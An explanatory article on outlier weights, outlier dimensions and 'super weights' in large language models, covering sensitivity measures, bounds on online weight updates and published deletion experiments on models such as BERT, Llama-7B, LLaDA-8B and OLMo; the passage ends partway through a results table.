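# Outlier weights and uneven parameter sensitivity in large language models

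## What it means for a model to be sensitive to one weight

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction from the text so far and from its weights, which are numbers that training sets through many small corrections. Current models have billions of weights. Most matter little individually, but a few matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that some models stop producing coherent text when a single weight is set to zero.

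This unevenness first drew attention in work on compression, where engineers must decide which weights they can safely alter. It also matters for models that keep learning after release. Most developers freeze a model's weights before anyone uses it. An online update changes the weights while the model is in service, a practice that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) places between frozen weights and offline training. The update can be based on the text the model is processing or, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) explains, on a reward the system derives from the model's own sampled answers.

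A simple safety rule for a model that changes its weights while in service would be that no weight may change by more than a fixed amount, ε. Some weights matter far more than others, so how far the model's behaviour can move under this rule depends on where each changed weight sits in the computation and on what later steps do with the number it helps to produce.

### One token's path through a transformer layer

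Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have different weights. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, typically several thousand numbers long. This vector starts the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector after the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added.

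A layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. In most current designs, neither block works on the residual stream directly. The model first makes a rescaled copy, usually with the method that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced under the name RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Here x is the vector of n numbers, and gᵢ is a learned gain for coordinate i. Multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the result unchanged, because the divisor grows by the same factor. But all n coordinates share that divisor, so if one grows very large, the others shrink in the normalised copy.

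The attention block lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Three weight matrices turn each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, which gives one score s per token, and the softmax function converts those scores into shares:

shareⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The shares are positive and add up to one. The block averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, raising one token's score by 1 multiplies the ratio of its share to any other token's by about 2.7. Changing a score has much less effect once one token has nearly all of the total.

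The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Many open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 among them, use a gated version that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, called SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The gate projection W and the up projection V each expand the token's vector into a longer intermediate vector. Swish multiplies each number u by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with u, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the two intermediate vectors entry by entry. When both numbers in an entry are large, their product is even larger, so gated blocks can produce intermediate values far above the average.

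The last matrix, W₂, is the down projection (down_proj in code). It brings the intermediate vector back to the length of the residual stream, and each of its weights connects one intermediate value to one coordinate of the stream. Its output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a changed weight in an early layer can affect the input of every later layer. The matrix is also practical to update while the model is in use, and Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose it as the part to adapt in *In-Place Test-Time Training*.

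### Loss and perplexity

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. An increase of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent, whatever the starting loss.

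Perplexity is convenient because it summarizes a model's predictions in one number, and Shazeer considered its logarithm on unseen text a good indicator of model quality. But because perplexity is an average over a particular text, a change that ruins a model's arithmetic may barely change its perplexity on news articles.

Much of the evidence about small weight changes comes from quantization, which stores weights or activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) with fewer bits. The simplest form rounds each value to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, so a value within the grid's range moves by at most half the distance between adjacent points.

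### Four ways to change a weight

A model's sensitivity to a weight is how much its output or loss changes for a given kind and size of change to that weight. Both the kind and the size must be specified because researchers use at least four different tests, and a weight can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

*Deletion* sets the weight to zero, so the size of the change depends on the weight: a weight of 2 changes by 2, and a weight of 0.001 changes by 0.001. *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla on removing weights from neural networks, defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it.

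*Adding a small fixed amount* moves every weight by the same distance, whatever its current value. This test corresponds most closely to a limit of ε on each weight.

The same small percentage change moves a large weight further than a small one. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) base an importance score on such proportional changes. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and show that the product, apart from its sign, is the first-order change in the loss per unit of proportional change in the weight.

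*Great enlargement* at least doubles the weight. Unlike deletion, which can't change a weight by more than its own size, enlargement has no limit. Yu and colleagues included a moderate version when they multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. Hardware faults can cause more extreme cases, since one flipped bit in the exponent of a stored number can change its size by many orders of magnitude.

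### What derivatives can predict

Testing billions of weights one by one would take far too long, so researchers usually estimate sensitivity from derivatives. If L is the loss and a single weight w changes by δ, the Taylor expansion gives

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g·δ + ½·h·δ²

The gradient g is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, and the curvature h is the second derivative, which measures how quickly that slope changes. The change in the weight, δ, is ε for a fixed nudge and 0.01·w for a one percent increase. These two kinds of change can rank weights in opposite orders of importance. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 10, and another is 2 with a gradient of 0.1. If we keep only the gradient term, adding 0.01 to each weight changes the loss by about 0.1 for the small weight and 0.001 for the large one. Increasing each weight by one percent changes the loss by about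 0.0001 for the small weight and 0.002 for the large one.

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient term because they assumed that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) kept it because training often stops before reaching a minimum. The term matters even more for online updates, since a gradient-based update changes the weights only when the gradient on the new data is not zero. A model may be near a minimum for its original training text but far from one for the text it processes after deployment.

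The same formula may be inaccurate for deleting a weight, which means setting δ = −w. The expansion uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the weight's current value and omits terms in δ³ and higher powers, which are negligible for a tiny step but may dominate for a large one. Laurent and colleagues warn that such models of the loss hold only in a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

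RMSNorm provides a simple example of how derivatives at a weight's current value can fail to predict the effect of setting it to zero. Suppose a residual stream has just two coordinates, with values 100 and 1, and the 100 comes from a weight of 2 acting on an input of 50. With gains of 1, normalisation turns the second coordinate into about 0.014. Adding 0.001 to the weight raises the first coordinate to 100.05 before normalisation and lowers the normalised second coordinate by about 0.05 percent. Setting the weight to zero removes the large coordinate from the divisor, so the normalised second coordinate rises to 1.41, about a hundred times its former value. A second-order Taylor expansion around the original weight predicts only 0.042.

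Even for small steps, the formula is also limited because it describes a change to only one weight, while an online update usually changes many. The full expansion then has a cross term for every pair of weights. These terms come from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues called this matrix enormous for a network of 2,600 weights, where it has about 6.5 million entries. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have roughly 5 × 10¹⁹. Researchers therefore often keep only the diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature, and lose the information about how changes to different weights reinforce or cancel one another.

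### Why the input matters as much as the weight

A single output of a weight matrix is a linear unit, y = Σ wⱼxⱼ, which multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products. If wⱼ changes by δ and nothing else changes, y changes by exactly δ·xⱼ, regardless of the size of wⱼ. The gradient for wⱼ is therefore xⱼ times the slope of the loss with respect to y, and the curvature grows with the square of xⱼ, as Le Cun and colleagues derived. If two weights feed the same unit and one has an input a thousand times larger than the other's, that weight has a thousand times the gradient and a million times the curvature.

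Deleting a weight wⱼ changes the output y by −wⱼxⱼ, so the effect depends on both the weight and its input xⱼ. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this to argue against the older practice of removing the smallest weights. If a smaller weight has a much larger input, its product can be larger too, and removing it then does more harm. Their method scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input on a sample of text.

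The table applies all four tests to invented weights in one linear unit. The entries give the change in y.

| Weight | Input | Delete | Add 0.001 | Increase by 1% | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 500 | −0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3 | −6 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

Deleting the weight of 0.000001 barely changes the unit's output. But changing it by 0.001 moves the output as much as changing the weight of 0.01 by the same amount, because both weights multiply an input of 500. A weight of 2 on an input of 0.001 has little effect on the output in any of the tests, despite its size. An outlier weight, one much larger in magnitude than its neighbours, is therefore not necessarily sensitive.

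In a single linear unit, deleting a weight, changing it by a fixed percentage and enlarging it by a fixed factor all change the output in proportion to the weight times its input, so these three tests rank the weights identically. Adding a fixed amount to each weight gives a different ranking because the effect depends only on the input. In a whole model, the first three rankings no longer match, because softmax, gating and normalisation respond very differently to large changes than to small ones.

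### The uniform bound

A uniform bound is a rule that every weight may change by at most the same amount ε. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, express it for a weight matrix W as the set of all matrices Ŵ with

|Ŵᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every row i and column j.

They study the worst matrix in that set, for networks much simpler than a transformer. In the worst case, every nudge is in the direction that makes the effects add up, while many of the nudges in an ordinary update may partly cancel. A guarantee that covers the worst case therefore needs a much smaller ε than one that covers only ordinary updates.

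The rule limits every weight to the same absolute change, so small weights can change much more in relative terms than large ones. With ε = 0.001, an update can erase any weight of magnitude 0.001 or less, or reverse the sign of a smaller one, but it can change a weight of 2 by no more than 0.05 percent. A single update under this bound therefore cannot delete a large weight, regardless of how deleting it would affect the model.

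That protection may not last if the limit applies to each step separately. After T updates, a weight can be as far as T·ε from its starting value, so 2,000 steps of 0.001 in the same direction are enough to bring a weight of 2 to zero. Ordinary training already has an approximate limit per step. Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced the widely used training algorithm Adam, show that each step changes a weight by at most about the step size α, for which they suggest a default of 0.001. (At their default settings, a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step can move about three times as far.) Adam does not limit how far a weight can move over many steps.

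A limit on total drift restricts how far the weights can move from a saved reference copy, usually the model as released. Research on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, offers two ways to do this. One adds a penalty to the loss based on distance from the reference. The other, projection, moves the weights back inside the permitted region whenever a training step takes them outside it. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) favours projection where the limit has to hold, because a penalty only discourages violations. If every weight has the same limit ε, projection clips any weight that is more than ε from its reference value back to the nearest edge of its permitted interval. A single cap on the overall Euclidean distance would instead let one weight account for all the permitted drift.

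Even with a limit on total drift, sensitivities can change over a sequence of updates, because each update acts on weights that earlier ones have already changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets up this situation with twenty facts taught one after another. By the twentieth update, the model has already changed nineteen times, and measurements from before release may no longer describe the inputs and gradients that make a weight sensitive.

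## Feature dimensions with outsized influence

Three years before Yu and colleagues reported single critical weights, researchers had found that a model can depend heavily on a few coordinates of the residual stream. An outlier dimension, also called an outlier feature or outlier channel, is a coordinate whose values are far larger than those of other coordinates across many layers or tokens. To test whether a model depends on one, researchers usually set it to zero throughout the model and compare the damage with that from zeroing randomly chosen coordinates. The models used in the experiments from 2021 to 2023 are now mostly of historical interest, but later work still relies on the definitions and thresholds from those experiments.

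### Removing two dimensions from BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied BERT and its relatives, which fill in hidden words in a text instead of continuing it. BERT ends each layer with LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the average and adds a learned bias:

yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, γᵢ is the scaling factor for coordinate i, and βᵢ is its bias. The result goes straight to the next layer, so setting γᵢ and βᵢ to zero makes coordinate i of that result zero for every token.

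To find candidates, the team looked for coordinates where both parameters lay at least three standard deviations from their layer average in at least half of the layers. They adjusted this rule by hand for some models, lowering the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a model of the same family, and accepting a third of the layers for the deeper BERT-large. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, had two outlier dimensions, numbers 308 and 381.

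Removing one dimension from all 12 layers means zeroing 24 parameters. In RoBERTa, removing the most damaging dimension raised the loss on hidden words from 1.99 to 5.23, and perplexity from about 7 to 187. Removing both outlier dimensions from BERT-base, 48 parameters, raised its loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing random dimensions instead gave average losses of 2.03 for RoBERTa and 2.31 for BERT-base.

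Parameter size explains only part of the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, along with their scaling factors, the loss rose to 3.42. When they selected the largest scaling factors instead and zeroed those with their biases, the loss was 2.74. Zeroing the same number of parameters did more harm when they all belonged to the same two coordinates across layers. Zeroing those two coordinates in only the first or only the last layer had little effect.

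The team also fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and removed the two dimensions from the finished models. Every score fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while removing random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on average. The effects of the two dimensions differed by task. Removing 308 alone lowered the score on a test of sentence similarity (STS-B) by 23.4 points and the score on a test of grammatical acceptability (CoLA) by only 2.2. Removing 381 lowered the STS-B score by 4.4 points and the CoLA score by 22.2.

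Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test over five fine-tuning runs. On MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the two dimensions lowered average accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while removing a random pair left it unchanged.

For models that keep learning, the order of the steps matters. Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the dimensions first and fine-tuned afterwards, and most of the performance came back:

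| GLUE task | Full model | Change if removed after fine-tuning | Change if removed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 88.8 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP | 89.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| RTE | 61.7 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | 87.2 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

The team had expected much of this recovery, because even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well. The scores don't show whether the model's general ability to predict hidden words also returned, but they suggest that later training can sometimes compensate for the loss of an important dimension. This fine-tuning did not limit how far each weight could move, and a small limit ε might prevent the same recovery.

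### The same test in larger models

GPT-style models also have outlier dimensions. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found them while trying to store large models with 8 bits per number, and solved the problem by keeping those few dimensions at 16 bits. In the vectors that enter the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix, they counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at 6 percent of token positions. Other coordinates usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5.

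These thresholds were practical choices. The magnitude threshold of 6 was low enough that storing everything above it at higher precision removed the loss from 8-bit storage. The team set the other two so that the smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension.

The table gives their counts for eight of the ten models they examined. Perplexity is measured on C4, a collection of web text, and "fairseq" is a family of models from Meta.

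| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
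| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. Zeroing the outlier dimensions, at most seven per model, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for zeroing seven random dimensions. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also reduced the largest share of attention that a token gave to any single token, from about 40 percent to about 20 percent on average.

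### Does size or training cause the outliers?

The evidence that the outliers spread to every layer at a sharp size threshold is weak. Dettmers and colleagues described a sudden change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, which many later papers took as a threshold that models cross as they grow. But the 6-billion-parameter model was GPT-J, which came from a different developer and used different training software than the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model. The next smaller fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, or it could have been gradual.

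When the team ordered the models by perplexity instead of size, the outliers spread smoothly as predictions improved, rather than appearing at a threshold. They concluded that size was only one of several factors affecting the outliers.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested this more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023). They trained 6-billion-parameter models that shared one architecture but differed in their training settings, then measured how much performance each lost when they rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. Models trained with stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lost less performance. The average loss was 0.09 percent with a decay of 0.1 and 1.36 percent with a decay of 0.001.

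The number format used in training also mattered. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but fp16 has a narrower range. With a weight decay of 0.01, the model trained in fp16 lost 1.73 percent, while the one trained in bf16 lost nothing.

Using the settings that worked best, they then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest had an average benchmark score of 77.3 before rounding and 77.4 after. None of the models had outlier dimensions under the criterion from *LLM.int8()*.

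This result rules out the idea that growth alone must produce outlier dimensions of that kind, but it doesn't show that all dimensions in the models behaved alike. A fixed cutoff of 6 depends on the general scale of a model's activations. When Ahmadian and colleagues instead counted values more than four standard deviations above the mean, their final 6-billion-parameter model had seven outlier dimensions and the 410-million-parameter one had 55. Neither count was clearly related to how much rounding degraded a model. They tested the models by rounding them, without zeroing any dimensions, so their experiments don't show whether removing one of those seven would have broken the model.

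Later work also suggests that model design and training affect outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a modified transformer block that matched the loss of a standard one at 7 billion parameters while keeping outliers small. *S2D* (2026) compares three image models with the same architecture, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Outliers were larger in the models trained for longer and with more compute, though the three also differ in their data and training objectives.

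Small models can have outlier dimensions too. BERT-base has them with only 110 million parameters, and in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters developed a large value at a fixed dimension on the first token. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it has outlier dimensions, so developers have to check the trained model.

### Frequent tokens and concentrated attention

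Token frequency may help explain why a model depends so heavily on one coordinate. Puccetti and colleagues found that in both BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the value at an outlier dimension correlated with the token's frequency in the training text far more strongly than at random dimensions. When they zeroed the outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

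BERT's attention often concentrates on punctuation and on the special markers that begin and end its input, but this concentration also disappeared in the example they examined. This is consistent with the fall in the largest attention share that Dettmers and colleagues measured in GPT-style models.

Frequency doesn't fully explain the harm from removing BERT's two outlier dimensions. Removing dimension 381 did the most harm in the middle layers, where its correlation with frequency was strongest. Dimension 308 correlated strongly with frequency in the early layers, but removing it increased the loss on masked words most in the final layers.

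In an image transformer, removing two outlier dimensions lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on a task with 100 categories but barely changed it on one with 10. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model and suggested that the models' tiny vocabularies, of 30 to 40 tokens, might be the reason.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines the same question in eight newer open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo 2. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in the last layer greatly reduced prediction accuracy in most of them, while zeroing a similar number of random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1 percent. The two exceptions, OPT-13B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, lost very little accuracy when the outlier dimensions were zeroed.

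The researchers also ran the reverse test, zeroing everything except the outlier dimensions. Several models then kept predicting a few very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma for Qwen. The researchers concluded that these dimensions push a model towards frequent tokens.

This need not conflict with the BERT result, where removing outlier dimensions led to *more* predictions of common tokens, because the two tests intervened at different places. Zeroing a coordinate in every layer of BERT disrupts all the later computation, and the damaged model may predict common words by default. Zeroing one in the last layer of a newer model mostly affects the final scores for each token.

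### LLaDA-8B and other recent tests

The most extreme recent case comes from diffusion language models, which start from a text with many masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared one such model, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture but writes one token at a time.

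At every token position and through roughly the first half of the layers, coordinate 3848 in LLaDA-8B held a value up to five times as large as the next largest outlier. Removing this coordinate lowered accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 83 points, to zero. When asked about the price of drinking glasses, the altered model repeated the word "buy". Removing coordinate 291, the one with the highest magnitude in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy by only 4 points, to 79 percent.

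Llama may have critical dimensions despite this contrast. Its five largest coordinates have similar magnitudes, and the top one changes in almost every layer, so removing a single coordinate leaves the other large ones in place. The earlier tests on GPT-style models removed all the outlier dimensions together, as did the 2025 test in which a Llama model lost much of its accuracy.

It is also unclear why LLaDA-8B developed this dependence. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of each type, and the diffusion version did not develop a comparable coordinate. They attribute this to the model's size, but outliers of other kinds often appear in models that small, so size may not be the explanation. Dream-7B, another diffusion model, doesn't share the pattern either, but it started from the weights of an ordinary Qwen model and still resembles it closely.

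LLaDA-8B also shows that a deletion test can be a poor guide to the effect of small changes. The model fails completely without one coordinate, yet when Conzelmann and colleagues stored its weights with only 3 bits each, its GSM8K score fell by just 1.8 percent. Their rounding method adjusts the remaining weights to offset its own errors, so its changes are gentler than arbitrary ones of the same size. Even so, the same method lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 64.7 percent, although that model is far less vulnerable to the deletion.

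The damage from removing a dimension may also depend on how researchers remove it. Conzelmann and colleagues think that coordinate 3848 acts like a constant offset. If so, deleting it removes a fixed value that later layers were trained to use, and replacing it with its average might do much less damage.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of replacement to Llama-3.2-3B. The mean was not always an adequate substitute for outlier channels, since using it raised perplexity from 7.83 to as much as 61.94, depending on the component and the cutoff. In the query, key and value projections, however, with a cutoff of two standard deviations, replacing the outlier channels gave a perplexity of 10.97, compared with 14.04 for the same number of random channels, so an outlier channel can matter less than an ordinary one.

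### How many weights one dimension involves

Removing a dimension affects far more of a model's parameters than the few that are set to zero. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 35,000 weights multiply any given coordinate of the normalised residual stream, for a total of about 1.1 million across the 32 layers. Zeroing 64 normalisation gains, two per layer, would zero that coordinate at the input to every attention and feed-forward block, which has exactly the same effect on those blocks as deleting all 1.1 million weights. The 24 parameters in the RoBERTa experiment had such a large effect for a similar reason, since each acted on every token and affected everything that later layers computed from that coordinate.

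If each weight can change by at most ε, the large values in an outlier dimension matter even when the dimension is not removed. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues examined, the most common outlier had a median value of −58, while ordinary coordinates rarely exceeded 3.5 in magnitude. Changing a weight by 0.001 therefore shifts a unit's output by about 0.058 if the weight multiplies the outlier, but usually by no more than 0.0035 if it multiplies an ordinary coordinate. The outlier also kept the same sign almost everywhere, so the change would shift the output in the same direction for most tokens. None of the removal experiments tested whether that shift would harm the model's predictions.

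These experiments also cannot identify which weights make the coordinate large. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 590,000 weights in the attention output matrices and down projections write to each coordinate of the residual stream. The large value could come from a single weight or from thousands acting together, and distinguishing these cases requires changing the weights individually.

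## Single weights whose removal makes a model collapse

Yu and colleagues traced the largest value in Llama-7B's residual stream to a single weight. Deleting that weight reduced the value by 75 percent and left the model unable to write coherent text. They call such a weight a super weight because of the damage its removal causes. Size matters little, since some larger weights in the same model can be removed without harm.

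### How to find a super weight

Each output of a down projection is a sum of many products of a weight and an input. If one input xₖ and the weight Wⱼₖ that connects it to the output yⱼ are both far larger than the others, then yⱼ ≈ Wⱼₖxₖ. The weight's row is then the index of the large output, and its column is the index of the large input.

The search has four steps:

1. Run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of every down projection.
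2. Look for a layer where both spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from 0, with the input spike at position 7003 and the output spike at position 3968.
3. Read off the weight, which is in row 3968 and column 7003. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the two, but this matrix has only 4,096 rows, so 7003 must be the column.)
4. Set the weight to zero and run the prompt again. If large spikes remain, repeat the search.

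Each round needs one pass through the model and no gradients. It yields only a candidate weight, so the researcher still has to check whether deleting it harms the model. The code for *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) flags a candidate when both the input and the output of a layer's down projection contain an activation above 50.

Yu and colleagues argue that one prompt is enough to find super weights because the spikes appear whatever the text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked this on OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every passage, and the next most frequent position did so on 63 percent of them. The spikes are stable in this model,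 but that doesn't prove that the model depends on the weights behind them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B.

### Deleting one weight from Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues compared the original Llama-7B with two altered copies. They deleted only the super weight in one copy and kept it in the other, where they deleted the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of them larger than the super weight. The first seven rows of the table show accuracy in percent on standard benchmarks.

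| Test | Original | Super weight deleted | 7,000 other weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 |
| WinoGrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 |
| **Average accuracy** | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 |
| **Perplexity on C4** | 7.08 | 763.65 | 7.57 |
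| **Perplexity on WikiText-2** | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 |

On WikiText-2, deleting the super weight raised the loss by about 5.4, roughly 77 times the increase of about 0.07 from deleting the 7,000 other weights together.

The damaged model scored 35 percent, above the average of about 30 percent that Yu and colleagues give for guessing, so they overstate slightly when they describe its remaining accuracy as guessing. The collapse is clearest on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage without any options. The other six tests are multiple choice, so a badly damaged model can still score points by ranking the options roughly correctly.

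The damaged model is strongly biased toward common words and punctuation, much as BERT was without its outlier dimensions. Over 500 prompts, the deletion made "the" about twice as likely, the full stop five times and the comma ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. After the deletion, the most likely continuation was "the", at 9.0 percent.

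The super weight acts largely by producing a massive activation, an extremely large value that appears at a fixed coordinate and a few token positions almost regardless of the text. But when Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and restored the massive activation, they recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The weight also multiplies an intermediate value for every other token, and deleting it changes those products.

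### How many there are and where

Yu and colleagues published a directory of the super weights they found in nine models. Layers are numbered from 0, and the row is the residual stream coordinate that the weight writes to.

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama 30B | 3 | 3 (two), 10 | 5633 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
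| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
| OLMo 7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 2 (three), 4 (three) | 525, 1113, 1693 |

In each model except Phi-3 mini, all the listed weights write to a single exceptional coordinate. Each of these models has between one and four such weights.

The paper's directory lists four super weights for OLMo-7B, and one of them is in layer 24 of 32. This contradicts the paper's claim that super weights are always in an early layer. The paper also says that they are always in the down projection, but its search examines only down projections, so it could not have found them anywhere else.

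For models with several entries, the directory doesn't show whether each weight is critical by itself. *Superweight Damage Repair in OLMo-1B Utilizing a Single Row* describes a test of this in which an independent researcher set only one of OLMo-1B's two listed weights to zero (row 1764, column 1710). According to *Superweight Surgery*, apparently an account of the same project, this was enough to reproduce the collapse. A small patch to a single row of weights then repaired most of the damage, similar to BERT's recovery after fine-tuning.

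### Making a super weight larger

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and measured average accuracy on the seven benchmarks. Amplifying them raised the average slightly in all four models for which the paper gives scores:

| Model | Original average | Best average with amplification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 70.12 | 70.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 13B | 72.39 | 72.49 | 0.10 |
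| Llama 30B | 75.27 | 75.33 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.05 | 74.09 | 0.04 |

These gains are weak evidence that the weights should be larger. The team picked the factor that gave each model the highest average on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be luck.

The effect of changing a super weight depends on the direction of the change. Each model's super weights could be enlarged somewhat without reducing its accuracy. Deleting a weight changes it by the same amount as doubling it, but in the opposite direction, and deletion made Llama-7B collapse. A sensitivity score based only on the size of the change would miss this difference.

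The experiment is less informative about small changes. A multiple-choice score changes only when the model's preferred option changes, so it may stay flat while the loss is already rising. The experiment also used widely spaced factors from 0 to 3, a much wider range than a uniform bound would allow. If a super weight has a value of 0.8, a limit of ε = 0.001 keeps the factor between 0.99875 and 1.00125, and the scores cannot show how steep the loss is in that interval.

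### Ten models and two ways of choosing weights

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion test on ten models. For five of them, they chose what to delete using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues. For the other five, they zeroed the two down-projection weights with the largest magnitudes. An infinite perplexity in the table means the measured value grew beyond any finite number.

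| Model | Weights zeroed | Chosen by | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | published coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | published coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | published coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | published coordinates | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3 → 25.6 |
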